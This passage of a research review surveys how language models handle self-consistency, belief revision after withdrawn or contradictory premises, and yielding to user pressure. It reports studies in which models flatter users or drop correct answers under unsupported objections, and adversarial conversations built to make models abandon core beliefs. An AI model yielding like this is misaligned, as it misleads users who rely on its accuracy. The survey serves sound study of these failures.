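Developers could instead try to make the model itself more consistent. In *It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency*, Pres, Li and colleagues (2026) point out that ordinary training scores each answer separately. If the chatbot tells one driver that Mill Bridge dates from 1931 and another that it dates from 1928, such training does not detect the contradiction.

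They propose to score answers together. A function φ takes two related questions and the model's answers to them, and returns 0 if the answers stand in the right relation and −1 if they don't. For two wordings of the same question, the right relation is that the answers mean the same. Training then aims to maximize

*L* + λ · (average value of φ)

where *L* measures how well the individual answers match the training data or earn reward, and λ sets how much agreement counts. Without *L*, the model could satisfy φ trivially. A chatbot that dated every bridge in the country to 1931 would never disagree with itself about Mill Bridge.

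The rule for scoring agreement should fit how the statements are related. Pres and colleagues suggest that when two factual statements contradict each other, the model should call one true and the other false. This works for a statement and its exact denial, but not for contraries, which can both be false. Their own example pairs the claim that Meiji was the last emperor of modern Japan with the claim that the Meiji era fell in Japan's feudal period. Both are false, and a model that said so would lose a point under the rule as they write it. A better rule for contraries would penalize the model only for calling both true.

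Consistency training can also make a model's answers agree on a wrong one. Pres and colleagues cite experiments on models deliberately given flaws, in which this training sometimes made the models more inclined to tell users what they wanted to hear. A plausible reason is that φ rewards two answers for matching, regardless of which one changes. If the flattering answer was already more common, training can more easily make the answers agree on it.

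Their paper argues for a research program and draws on earlier, narrower methods. It doesn't establish how far such training would generalize, which is what a user would most want to know. A developer could test this by training a model on pairs of questions about bridges and checking whether its answers about tunnels also became more consistent. If they did, the model would have learned something about relating one answer to another, and not just the pairs it was trained on.

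### Whether the consistency belongs to the model

Suppose the county adds a solver to its chatbot, and the chatbot stops contradicting itself about bridges. The model itself may not have become more consistent, because its weights are unchanged and the contradictions would presumably return if the county switched the solver off.

People also rely on tools to stay consistent. An engineer who checks her figures with a spreadsheet still vouches for them, and few would credit the spreadsheet with her report's consistency. Mathematicians increasingly rely on Lean in the same way. Lean would reject a proof that contradicted one it had already accepted, as long as both started from the same consistent axioms. The checked part of OpenAI's collection is therefore consistent, whatever the model might say about those theorems in conversation.

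The comparison with the engineer works better for the version of the solver in which the model is shown the conflict and selects what to withdraw. This is roughly what a speaker does after someone points out that her claims don't fit together. In the other version, the system overwrites an answer with "unknown", and the model plays no part in the correction. On Brandom's account, speakers rely on each other for such reminders, so needing one doesn't disqualify the model. The change affects only that instance of the model, though, and doesn't carry over to the next conversation.

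So the answer depends on what someone wants to know. The driver uses the whole service, so she can judge it with the solver included, provided the solver covers her questions. A developer who wants to put the same model into a different product needs to know how it performs alone, and should test it in fresh conversations with the solver off. Consistency that came from training would remain, at least on the subjects the training covered.

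## Testing revision after a premise is withdrawn or contradicted

Consistency tests keep the facts fixed. The driver changed them when she reported what was in the register, and the chatbot had to work out which of its claims to drop and which to keep. Philosophers and computer scientists have studied this problem as a field of its own since the 1980s, and several recent tests of language models take their standards from that field.

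### The AGM theory of belief revision

The dominant theory of belief revision, AGM, is named after Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, who published it in 1985. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) explains that AGM represents a person's beliefs as a set of sentences, *K*, that contains everything its members entail. Nobody believes everything their beliefs entail, so the philosopher Isaac Levi proposed reading *K* as what a person is committed to believing, which is close to Brandom's idea of consequential commitment.

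AGM describes three kinds of change:

- Expansion, *K* + *p*, adds *p* and removes nothing. The result is Cn(*K* ∪ {*p*}), where Cn stands for all the logical consequences of a set.
- Contraction, *K* ÷ *p*, removes *p*, along with enough other beliefs that the rest no longer entail it. It adds nothing.
- Revision, *K* ∗ *p*, adds *p* and removes whatever would make the result inconsistent.

If the driver mentions that Mill Bridge has a footpath, the chatbot only has to add that claim (expansion). If she asks it to disregard a date she gave earlier, without offering another, it has to drop the date (contraction). The register contradicts what the chatbot said, so the chatbot has to add the new information and drop whatever conflicts with it (revision).

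An equation known as the Levi identity defines revision in terms of the other two operations:

*K* ∗ *p* = (*K* ÷ ¬*p*) + *p*

Here ¬ means "not". To accept that Mill Bridge has no weight limit, the chatbot first stops claiming that the bridge has one and then adds the new claim. Adding the new claim first would make *K* inconsistent, and in classical logic an inconsistent set entails every sentence.

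AGM's basic postulates for revision are:

| Postulate | In symbols | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | *K* ∗ *p* = Cn(*K* ∗ *p*) | The result contains everything it entails. |
| Success | *p* ∈ *K* ∗ *p* | The result contains the new information. |
| Inclusion | *K* ∗ *p* ⊆ *K* + *p* | The result contains nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the new information entail together. |
| Vacuity | If ¬*p* ∉ *K*, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* + *p* | If the new information contradicts nothing, revision only adds it. |
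| Consistency | *K* ∗ *p* is consistent if *p* is | The result contains no contradiction unless the new information is itself contradictory. |
| Extensionality | If *p* and *q* are logically equivalent, then *K* ∗ *p* = *K* ∗ *q* | Equivalent wordings have the same effect. |

Contraction has similar postulates and a more disputed one called Recovery, *K* ⊆ (*K* ÷ *p*) + *p*, which requires that removing a belief and then adding it back restores all the original beliefs. Suppose someone reads that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, learns that the book was a novel, and stops believing that Cleopatra had any children. A reliable source then tells her that Cleopatra did have a child. Recovery would also restore her belief that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter, though her only evidence for that was the novel.

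### A worked example

Suppose the chatbot starts with three claims:

- *a*: Mill Bridge dates from before 1950.
- *a* → *b*: If Mill Bridge dates from before 1950, it has a weight limit.
- *c*: Ford Bridge is open.

The model has inferred *b*, that Mill Bridge has a weight limit, from *a* and *a* → *b*. The driver then reads in a county notice that the bridge has no weight limit, so the new information is ¬*b*.

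The claim *b* has to go, and so does at least one of the two claims that entail it. The largest parts of the starting list that don't entail *b* are {*a*, *c*} and {*a* → *b*, *c*}. Contraction may keep either of these or only what they share, which is *c*. After adding ¬*b*, the chatbot ends up with one of three positions:

- It keeps the date. The bridge is old and has no limit, so the conditional is false.
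- It keeps the conditional. The bridge has no limit, so it does not date from before 1950. The chatbot now has to deny the date, and not just withdraw it.
- It keeps neither. The bridge has no limit, and the chatbot leaves open whether the date or the conditional was wrong.

Logic does not determine which of the three positions is right. Gärdenfors proposed ranking beliefs by their usefulness for inquiry and giving up the lowest, which would usually mean keeping laws of nature and giving up single facts. Participants in Vasileiou and colleagues' experiments mostly changed the rule instead, but the rules were everyday ones with obvious exceptions. Almeida and Casals (2026) point out in *From Doyle to AGM* that the theory gives little guidance on where the ranking should come from. A fair test would therefore accept all three positions, unless the tester has told the model which premise is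 more reliable.

All three positions keep *c*, because Ford Bridge is unrelated to the conflict. The six postulates alone don't guarantee this. A reasoner would satisfy all six even if she responded to every contradiction by discarding all her old beliefs and keeping only the new information and its consequences. The example keeps *c* because it applies contraction to a belief base, which is a list of the claims that someone holds independently. Relevance, a further postulate for belief bases, allows a claim to be removed only if it helps to entail the claim that has to be removed.

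Belief bases also explain how two people can hold the same beliefs, learn the same fact and rightly end up disagreeing. Abe and Bob both believe that the Liberal Party will support a steel subsidy and that Ms. Smith, a Liberal member of parliament, will vote for it. Abe has separate grounds for each belief, while Bob expects her to vote for it if and only if the party supports it. When they learn that the party is against the subsidy, Abe should still expect her to vote for it and Bob should not. A tester who doesn't know a model's grounds for a claim cannot tell whether the model should give it up, so most tests supply all the premises.

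### Accepting everything, and changing more than once

The most controversial postulate is Success, because it requires a reasoner to accept whatever anyone tells her. If the driver reported that the Romans built Mill Bridge, a sensible chatbot would doubt the report. Logicians have developed alternatives in which a reasoner accepts only credible information, or only part of the information. A language model's high score on Success is therefore good only if the new information deserved to be believed. The experiments below mostly avoid this problem by making the tester the authority on the facts, but an objection without evidence doesn't give the tester that authority.

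The basic postulates also cover only one change at a time and leave open how a second revision should relate to the first. In 1997 Adnan Darwiche and Judea Pearl proposed four more. According to one of them, if *q* entails ¬*p*, then

(*K* ∗ *p*) ∗ *q* = *K* ∗ *q*

Suppose *K* contains the date 1931. The driver reports that the register lists 1962 (*p*), then realizes that she misread it and that it lists 1931 (*q*). The two dates conflict, so the result should be *K* ∗ *q*, as if she had never mentioned 1962. Since *K* already contained 1931, *K* ∗ *q* is the same as *K* by Vacuity. The chatbot should therefore return to its original beliefs, including the weight limit. This result is hard to object to, although logicians still disagree about how best to extend the theory to repeated change.

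### Which postulates models break

*AGM-Bench*, a 2026 benchmark, uses 2,400 artificial scenarios to test AGM postulates and those of Darwiche and Pearl. All seven models tested usually accepted the new information and stayed consistent. But they regularly violated Inclusion and the Preservation postulate, which *AGM-Bench* describes as the stability of unrelated beliefs. In the bridge example, such a model would accept the county notice and drop the weight limit, but also stop saying that Ford Bridge is open.

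The models satisfied the two easier postulates, which a model could satisfy by accepting the notice and forgetting everything else. *AGM-Bench* protects unrelated beliefs from a contradiction more strictly than AGM theory does, but a user would want that protection. In AGM theory, breaking Inclusion means adding claims that neither the old beliefs nor the new information support. *AGM-Bench* describes Inclusion more loosely, as minimal change.

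Over several revisions, the models both held on to retracted information and dropped beliefs that the new evidence did not affect. The reasoning models o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 handled single revisions better than ordinary chat models, but got worse faster as revisions accumulated. Both date from early 2025, so newer models may well behave differently.

### When a reason goes but the answer stands

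Suppose the chatbot had two reasons for expecting a weight limit, the bridge's age and an engineer's report. If the driver withdraws the claim about the bridge's age, the chatbot should still expect a limit because of the report. In *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, Park, Lim and Choi (2026) tested how ten open models handle such cases.

In the simplest task, the model must choose the candidate who has priority or, if nobody does, the one with the highest score. In one item, A has 7 points, B has 9 and C has 5, and B has priority, so the right answer is B. The next message withdraws the statement that B has priority and repeats the question. The right answer is still B, but now because B has the highest score. In other items, the candidate who loses priority doesn't have the highest score, so the answer should change.

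If *E*₀ is the original evidence and the tester withdraws *R*, the correct new answer is whatever follows from the remaining evidence, *E*₁ = *E*₀ ∖ *R*. The tester never asserts the opposite of *R*. Park and colleagues also adapted three existing tests: bAbI, which tests tracking of changing situations, and FOLIO and ProofWriter, which test logical inference. The table gives average accuracy for the ten models, which answered immediately or after writing a brief reason.

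| Task | Before the withdrawal | Answer should stay, immediate | Answer should stay, with reason | Answer should change, immediate | Answer should change, with reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a candidate | 100% | 46.7% | 74.5% | 93.1% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 79.8% | 56.4% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 53.5% | 81.3% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 41.2% | 42.3% | 58.4% |

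On the candidate task, the models answered correctly every time at first, but they switched away from the correct answer more than half the time when only one of its two supports was removed. When the answer should have changed, they were right 93.1% of the time. Choosing randomly between the other two candidates would have been right only half the time, so the models were not switching at random. They seem to have compared the scores but often left out the candidate who had lost priority. Some of the written reasons appear to compare only the other two.

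Part of the gap may come from models misreading the instruction to withdraw "B has priority" as meaning that B is no longer a candidate. People might occasionally read it that way too, but Park and colleagues did not test them. A follow-up could state that B is still a candidate and measure how much of the gap disappears.

Individual models also differed widely from the average. Qwen3-14B was right 17.1% of the time when the answer should stay the same and 100% when it should change, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 91.1% and 96.8%. Llama is the older and smaller model, so the problem does not always shrink as models get larger.

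On FOLIO, which has no candidates to exclude, accuracy was also much lower when the answer should stay the same than when it should change. Some of those errors existed before the withdrawal, since the models began at only 63.1% accuracy. But when the answer should change, they were more accurate than they had been at the start, which suggests a bias toward "unknown". In ordinary logic, removing a premise can never make a new conclusion follow, so "true" or "false" can only change to "unknown". A model that answers "unknown" after every withdrawal will get those changes right, but it will get the answers that should have stayed "true" or "false" wrong.

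Having models write a brief reason before answering helped on every task. It helped most on the candidate task when the answer should stay the same, though about a quarter of those answers were still wrong. Reminders helped less. In a comparison of five models answering immediately, telling them to consider the remaining evidence raised accuracy in those same cases by 8.6 points, while a general request to be accurate raised it by 7.0 points. Averaged over all four tasks, the gains were 3.2 and 1.4 points.

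Fine-tuning, or further training on examples of the task, worked much better. After Park and colleagues fine-tuned five models on the candidate task, all five scored at least 98.8% when the answer should stay the same. However, the same training added only 6.0 points on FOLIO, 5.8 on bAbI and 2.0 on ProofWriter, and it lowered Llama's FOLIO score by 10.8 points. A plausible explanation is that the candidate task has a shortcut. The right answer after any withdrawal is the candidate with the highest score, so a model can learn to pick it without considering what was withdrawn.

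The experiment shows that a model can follow a rule perfectly and still respond wrongly when one reason is withdrawn. All ten models tested are open and fairly small (the largest has 32 billion weights), so the experiment doesn't show whether the best commercial models do this.

### An earlier sign of the same trade-off

Wilie, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2024), in *Belief Revision*, found that models struggle to do well at both updating and keeping a conclusion. Their test, Belief-R, borrows a task from psychology. A model reads that a woman will study late in the library if she has an essay to finish, and that she has one. It should conclude that she will study late.

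Then the model reads a third statement. If it is "If the library stays open, she will study late in the library", most people withdraw the conclusion, because they take an open library to be a requirement. If it is "If she has textbooks to read, she will study late in the library", most people keep the conclusion, because the textbooks are another possible reason to study late. Across about 30 models, those that were better at withdrawing the conclusion in the first case tended to be worse at keeping it in the second.

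The scoring is open to question, though. The task is to say what must follow if all the statements are true. In strict logic, the first two statements still entail that she will study late, regardless of the third, about the library. A model that answers by strict logic would lose marks for not reading the statement as people do. So the trade-off could partly reflect different readings of "if", rather than different abilities to revise.

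### Corrections during a longer task

Helwe, AlRashed and Orabona, in *ReviseQA*, add or remove facts and rules turn by turn during a conversation, and report that models often lose logical consistency as they update. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Models Change Their Minds?*, measured the errors more precisely with the BeliefTrack benchmark, in which a model must list every hypothesis that the evidence still allows. Software computes the correct list after each turn.

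In one of BeliefTrack's two settings, the model has to discover a rule about groups of three numbers. Suppose the possible rules are that the numbers ascend, that their sum is more than 10, and that the largest exceeds the smallest by at most 5. A game could go like this:

| Turn | Evidence | Rules still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3, 8, 1 does not fit | Ascending; difference of at most 5 |
| 2 | 4, 5, 6 fits | Ascending; difference of at most 5 |
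| 3 | −1, 7, 8 fits | Ascending |
| 4 | Correction: −1, 7, 8 does not fit | Difference of at most 5 |

The second turn tests whether the model keeps its list when the evidence rules nothing out. The fourth turn requires it to bring back a rule it had eliminated and eliminate the one it had settled on, so withdrawing only its latest conclusion would not be enough.

Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, failed 47% of the items that tested keeping the list and 60% of those that tested a correction. An item counted as failed if the model made the relevant mistake in any of three runs. If the runs were independent, the model failed about 19% and 26% of single runs. The older Qwen2.5-7B failed almost every item. Failures became more common when more turns separated the mistaken evidence from its correction, so a driver who corrects a mistake many turns later has more reason to check the chatbot's answers.

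Xu and colleagues then used reinforcement learning to reward Qwen3.5-9B for lists close to the correct one. Its failure rates in the number game fell to 6% and 8%. In the other setting, finding faults in electrical circuits, they fell from 43% to 20% for keeping the list and from 63% to 21% for corrections. This is better transfer than Park and colleagues found, perhaps because a model that has to list every surviving hypothesis has fewer shortcuts. But both settings ask for the same kind of list, so the model may partly have learned to handle that format.

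Larger models also made mistakes in a pilot study of 135 items from the number game, where Qwen3.5-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.2 had error rates ranging from 20% to 47%. Those items contained irrelevant remarks as well as evidence, so the error rates don't measure how well the models would revise without distractions.

### Premises that contradict each other

So far, someone has told the model what to withdraw or which evidence to correct. But the driver could also paste in two county documents that disagree about Mill Bridge without noticing the conflict.

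Islam, Ameen and Hamid (2026), in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point*, tested sixteen open models on premises that contradict each other. In one such problem, a model reads a chain of five rules, from "if X₀ then X₁" to "if X₄ then X₅", and is told that X₀ is true. Another line says that X₂ is false, although the rules imply that it is true. The model must then say whether X₅ is "True", "False" or "Indeterminate".

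The expected answer was "Indeterminate". The seven models trained to answer directly scored between 0% and 0.3%, usually answering "True" instead. The nine reasoning models scored between 7.5% and 72.5%. Most of the sixteen models could follow a consistent chain of 128 rules without a mistake, so the length of the chain did not cause the errors.

The expected answer, "Indeterminate", is sensible because the prompt gives no reason to prefer one correction over another. If the line about X₂ is wrong, X₅ is true, but if one of the first two rules is wrong, X₅ could be true or false. However, the prompt never told the models to answer "Indeterminate" when premises conflict. "True" is also a valid answer in classical logic, where contradictory premises entail every statement. Because of these two problems, which Islam and colleagues acknowledge, their scores reflect both how a model interprets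 the task and whether it notices the contradiction.

Models may report conflicts much more often when given an explicit way to do so. In *Existing LLMs Are Not Self-Consistent For Simple Tasks* (2025), models read contradictory statements about the relative locations of places and could either infer a relation or point out the inconsistency. The reasoning model o4-mini pointed it out 99% of the time, and GPT-4o 15% of the time. All 380 sets of statements were contradictory, though, so a model that always reported an inconsistency would have scored 100%.

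Another remedy is to train a model to check the premises before it uses them. *Conflict-Aware Fusion* (Bao, Fu and Witbrock, 2025) found that three very small models answered every question correctly, but got none right once the researchers added a contradiction. Training that made checking the facts the first step of reasoning raised accuracy on the contradictory cases to 100%. But the researchers generated all the questions from one template, so the model may have learned to recognize only one kind of contradiction.

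Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving versus Verifying*, separated checking from solving without any training. They gave models American tax cases and asked for the tax due, or for no answer if the facts did not determine one. In one case, Alice and Bob file separately, and the correct amount is $6,621. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the couple file jointly, GPT-5 mini still answered $6,621.

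This was typical of the four models that were accurate on ordinary cases: GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5. Given contradictory facts, they gave the original answer 63% to 76% of the time and declined to answer no more than 15% of the time. When the researchers removed a necessary fact instead, the models almost never gave the original answer. They couldn't calculate without an income, but when given two filing statuses they could pick one and finish the calculation.

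Yet the same four models identified 75% to 83% of the contradictions when they were asked, in a separate request, only whether the facts were sufficient and consistent. They wrongly reported a contradiction in at most 5.5% of the ordinary cases. Asking for the tax three times and checking whether the answers differed caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions, because a model can ignore the same sentence every time. Most of these models also ran with as little randomness as possible, which kept their answers alike.

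Some of the missed contradictions were not really contradictions. The models recognized 95% to 97% of conflicts about filing status but only 30% to 59% of conflicts about dependents. Someone can have a child and no dependents, because a child counts as a dependent only under certain conditions. The answer format also restricted the models to returning a number or nothing. An accountant, or a chatbot in an ordinary conversation, might calculate the tax on the likelier assumption and note the conflict.

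The driver should ask the model whether the two documents agree before she asks for a route, because a model that ignores a contradiction while working on another task may still recognize it when asked about it directly.

### Results for the strongest current models

There appear to be no published results of this kind for the strongest current models. The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these experiments are GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Both were tested on Sadowski and Chudziak's tax test, but GPT-5.2 got only 30% of the ordinary cases right and Claude Sonnet 4.6 only 18%, perhaps because they had to give a number without reasoning first. Their results on the contradictory cases are therefore hard to interpret.

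Stronger models probably make fewer of these mistakes, since writing out reasons helped in most of Park and colleagues' comparisons and o4-mini was very good at reporting inconsistencies. But reasoning did not always help, as the four models that kept calculating despite the tax contradictions all reason before answering, and the reasoning models in *AGM-Bench* deteriorated faster over repeated revisions.

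Anyone with access to a current model can run a small version of the missing test. The tester gives the model two independent reasons to believe Mill Bridge has a weight limit, along with an unrelated fact about Ford Bridge. After she withdraws one reason, the model should still affirm the limit. After she withdraws the other, it should answer that there isn't enough information to tell, and after she restores either one, it should affirm the limit again. Its answer about Ford Bridge should never change. Repeating the test with many bridges and varying the wording of the withdrawal would keep one misread instruction from deciding the result.

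## Telling justified revision from giving in to pressure

A change of answer is a justified revision if the new evidence or argument supports it, as the county register did when the driver reported its date. It is unsupported yielding if the model gives up a correct answer because someone objected without evidence, such as by writing only "are you sure?" Unsupported yielding is a form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. It is harmful because an ordinary user can be wrong about the facts, unlike a tester who withdraws a premise.

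### Why the rate of changed answers is not enough

Suppose two chatbots each answer 100 questions about bridges and get 60 right. A tester then objects to every answer, giving no evidence when the answer is right and showing the entry in a bridge register when it is wrong. The first chatbot drops 6 right answers and corrects 34 wrong ones, while the second drops 34 and corrects 6. Both change 40% of their answers, but the first finishes with 88 right and the second with 32.

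Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, therefore measure two rates:

yielding = right answers dropped after an unsupported objection ÷ answers right at first

updating = wrong answers corrected after evidence ÷ answers wrong at first

A good model has a low yielding rate and a high updating rate. Both rates count only final answers, so they miss cases where the model's reasoning stays right while its answer changes.

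The study tested four small open models on common misconceptions, obscure facts, true-or-false claims and math problems. The objection consisted of a wrong answer and the question "Are you sure?" The evidence was a short note supporting the correct answer, such as an encyclopedia extract or a worked solution. The prompt presented this note either as a reference or as something the user thought. The table shows results averaged across the four datasets.

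| Model | Right at first | Yielding | Updating, reference note | Updating, user's opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8% | 70.5% | 60.7% | 53.9% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 44.6% | 73.6% | 64.1% | 55.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 48.0% | 49.9% | 59.8% | 44.7% |
| Qwen3 8B | 52.9% | 17.1% | 53.7% | 40.0% |

Llama 3.1 corrected its wrong answers at a rate 7 percentage points higher than Qwen3 did, but it also abandoned its right answers at a rate 53 points higher. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of right answers kept and the share of wrong answers corrected, is 45% for Llama 3.1 and 68% for Qwen3. A model that ignored every message would score 50%, higher than Llama 3.1, because it would keep all its right answers and correct none of the wrong ones.

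Balanced accuracy gives the two kinds of mistake equal weight, which may not suit every use. If people mostly object when a chatbot is wrong, its updating rate matters more.

The two rates also come from different questions. The yielding rate covers questions a model got right at first, and the updating rate covers those it got wrong, which are probably harder for it. So Llama 3.1's higher yielding rate doesn't show that pressure moves it more than evidence would on the same question. Comparisons between models have a similar problem, because each model got different questions wrong.

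The averages hide large differences between datasets. On misconceptions, the models corrected only 7% to 17% of their wrong answers after reading a reference note. Some of these notes require an inference. For example, one question is which country is the smallest with an area of at least one square mile. According to the note, Nauru is the third-smallest country and covers 8.1 square miles, while Monaco, the second smallest, covers 0.8. A model that keeps a wrong answer after reading this may be resisting correction, or it may have failed to infer that the answer is Nauru.

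On true-or-false claims, the two Llama models and Gemma corrected 80% to 87% of their wrong answers but dropped 91% to 97% of their right ones. With only two options, a model that switches whenever it is questioned will correct all its mistakes without using the evidence. Qwen3 corrected 81% of its wrong answers and dropped 36% of its right ones, so it probably used the evidence.

### Training a model not to yield

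Ma and colleagues then trained the models on pairs of replies, one that kept the right answer under pressure and one that yielded. This reduced yielding in 12 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but in nine of those 12 it also made the model worse at accepting evidence. Llama 3.1 got worse by the most on true-or-false claims, where its rate of yielding fell by 33 points and its rate of accepting evidence fell by 54. Qwen3, which had yielded least before the training, yielded more on all four datasets afterward.

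Training models to accept evidence tended to make them yield more to pressure as well. On math problems, it raised Llama 3.1's updating rate by 15 points and its yielding rate by 12. Training models to accept evidence and resist pressure at the same time helped, but in 7 of 16 cases it still improved one rate and worsened another. Wilie and colleagues had found that models better at withdrawing conclusions tended to be worse at keeping them, and the training results show that the same trade-off can appear within a single model.

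The count of nine includes some very small losses, because a model's result counted as a trade-off if either updating rate fell at all. On the misconceptions test, a fall of 3 points was only about two answers. The training against yielding also didn't always come with a trade-off. On obscure facts, it lowered Llama 3.1's yielding rate by 42 points and raised its updating rate by about 10.

To explain the trade-off, Ma and colleagues estimated how much each neuron, a single unit in the network, shifted the model toward or away from the right answer after the tester's message. They then listed the 50 neurons that most influenced yielding and the 50 that most influenced updating. On the misconceptions test, the two lists shared between 32 and 45 neurons, depending on the model. Two random lists would almost never share one. Pressure and evidence also shifted the models' internal activity in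 similar directions.

This overlap helps explain why training against one behavior weakens the other. But the researchers compared both kinds of message with a conversation that had no second message, so neurons that respond to any follow-up, or that help the model settle on an answer for any reason, would appear on both lists. A neutral follow-up, such as "Please give your final answer", would have been a better comparison. The overlap also doesn't show that the models cannot distinguish pressure from evidence.

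### Who offers the evidence

Every model corrected fewer answers when the user offered the note as an opinion. The average fell by 7 to 15 points, although the content was the same.

Some of this caution may be reasonable. For an obscure fact, a model can judge a claim by little except its source, and a reference work deserves more trust than a stranger. But a model can check the steps of a worked math solution itself, and Gemma's updating rate on math problems still fell from 76% to 52% when the solution came from the user. The two Llama models dropped most of their right answers when a user merely suggested a wrong one, so they were not being careful about whom they trusted.

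### The objection and the answer it suggests

A user who replies "I think it was 1950. Are you sure?" both questions the chatbot's date and suggests another one. *Not One Belief* (Tran, 2026) tested the two parts separately on several small open models. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B, which got 119 of 200 trivia questions right and 81 wrong before the user replied.

| The user's reply | Wrong answers corrected (of 81) | Right answers lost (of 119) |
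|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the answer | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without suggesting an answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the correct answer without objecting | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the correct answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer without objecting | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

At least 80% of the 15 right answers lost after an objection with the correct answer were errors by the scoring software.

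Tran concludes that the model changes its answer because of the suggested answer, not the objection, which is mostly right for corrections. Stating the correct answer without an objection fixed 57 wrong answers, nearly as many as stating it with one, while objecting alone fixed only 12. But objecting alone also made the model abandon 60% of its right answers, so objections can change the model's answer without helping it find a better one.

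A model with a high updating rate may simply be copying the correct answer from the evidence, and it might copy a wrong answer just as readily. Tran gave four models real sentences from documents about each question, using only questions they had still got wrong when asked again. The models corrected 67% to 76% of these errors when the sentence contained the answer, and at most 12% when it didn't.

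Keeping an answer is sensible when a sentence doesn't settle the question. But such sentences also made the models drop between 22% and 70% of their correct answers, which is harder to defend. The models gave short answers without a chance to reason first, so a model that thinks before replying may use evidence better.

### Pressure and evidence on the same question

Using the same questions for both tests removes one of the weaknesses in Ma and colleagues' comparison. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (He, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models this way, on questions each model had answered correctly. In the hardest condition, the model's own answer, the user's claim and a supplied passage all differ. For example, the model dates Mill Bridge to 1931, the passage gives 1962, and the user insists on 1950.

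User pressure weakened the effect of evidence on Qwen3.5-9B. The model was supposed to follow a passage, and it did so 57% of the time when it saw only the passage, but 44% of the time when the user also pushed for a different answer. In the second case, it followed the user 23% of the time.

However, the researchers had chosen or altered the passages to support false answers. A model that kept its original answer was factually correct but lost marks. What He and colleagues call stubbornness may therefore sometimes have been good judgment, unless the model understood that it was supposed to trust the passage.

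They also had each model mark which words in the input were pressure and which were relevant evidence. Software then made the model pay less attention to the pressure and more to the evidence while it answered. With this change, Qwen3.5-9B followed the user in 6% of cases with pressure, down from 25%, and followed the passage in 60% of cases with conflicting evidence, up from 51%. So a model can give in to pressure less often without becoming less responsive to evidence. Similarly, Sadowski and Chudziak found that models could identify a problem in contradictory tax cases when asked about it directly, but ignored it while solving the case.

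### Resistance and correction in newer models

In *Geometric Parrots*, Jawaid, Hanif and colleagues (2026) ran a similar test in September 2026 on ten commercial and other hosted models that can read images. The models answered questions about computer-drawn scenes, such as whether a stack of blocks would tip over. A simulated user then either expressed doubt or asserted a different answer, sometimes with a reason. The user's answer was wrong if the model had been right, and right if the model had been wrong.

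As a control, the researchers also asked the models simply to give their final answer and subtracted the changes this caused. The table shows six of the ten models.

| Model | Right answers abandoned, minus control | Wrong answers corrected, minus control | Wrong answers corrected, total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 6.2% | 15.4% | 37.5% |
| Grok 4.6 | 10.8% | 28.0% | 31.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36.2% | 35.3% | 52.2% |
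| GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.9% | 58.4% | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 66.4% | 53.3% | 59.9% |
| Inkling | 72.8% | 58.2% | 61.8% |

Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.6 resisted wrong claims about equally well, but the challenges led Grok to correct nearly twice as many errors. Jawaid and colleagues take this as evidence that holding firm and accepting correction are separate abilities. However, Gemini corrected more of its errors in total (last column). It fixed about 22% of them when simply asked for its final answer, while Grok fixed about 3%.

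The corrections in this test are not quite justified revisions either, because a user who says "Actually the answer is 12" offers no evidence, whether or not 12 is right. But the model still has the image, so it can look again and accept only the claims that fit. Claude Sonnet 5 and Inkling accepted false claims at least as readily as true ones, which suggests that they rarely checked. The questions they first got wrong were probably harder, which may explain part of that result.

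Grok abandoned more of its right answers when the questions were harder. It abandoned 2% on the easiest questions, such as how many blocks are in a stack, and 26% on questions about what would happen if the scene changed. We would expect this if it gave way mainly when it was unsure. Claude Sonnet 5 abandoned between 66% and 71% at every level of difficulty, so uncertainty is a less likely explanation for its behavior.

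In a separate test, the models saw real answers from other models instead of an invented objection. After subtracting the control, all ten corrected between 9% and 35% of their errors. Five had a loss of right answers indistinguishable from zero, and only one lost more than 10%. The other models were probably often right on the same questions, so their answers were some evidence of the right answer. When the researchers invented three colleagues who all backed the same wrong answer, the models abandoned between 10% and 61% of their right answers.

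These figures probably don't show the models at their best, because the researchers set reasoning to low or turned it off wherever they could. GPT-5.6 Sol and Inkling answered with reasoning off, so differences between the models may partly reflect these settings.

### Whether any belief is beyond argument

People rarely give up the belief that 2 + 2 = 4, even when they cannot answer a clever argument against it. Sokol, Ganapini and Chawla (2026) asked in *Do LLMs have core beliefs?* whether language models hold on to any beliefs in this way. They describe a core belief as one that many other beliefs depend on, so giving it up would force widespread changes to them.

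Researchers tested language models on five claims: that the Earth is round, that the Moon landings happened, that evolution is true, that Madrid is the capital of Spain, and that 2 + 2 = 4. After affirming a claim, each model faced a long conversation designed to make it back down, without any evidence against the claim. They tested eight models available in October 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude Opus 4, and eight successors in February 2026, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.6.

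Every model in both groups backed down at some point. Social pressure was enough to make the older models back down, typically within three to eight turns. Some of the newer ones resisted social pressure, pointed out the contradictions the researchers were trying to exploit, and kept their position even when the user threatened to end the conversation. They backed down only after longer arguments about whether a language model can know anything.

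The experiment shows that each model could be made to back down, but not how often this would happen in an ordinary conversation. The researchers ran each conversation five times and counted a failure if the model backed down in any run. They also adapted their approach when a model resisted, which is a sensible way to look for weaknesses but makes the number of turns a poor measure of firmness.

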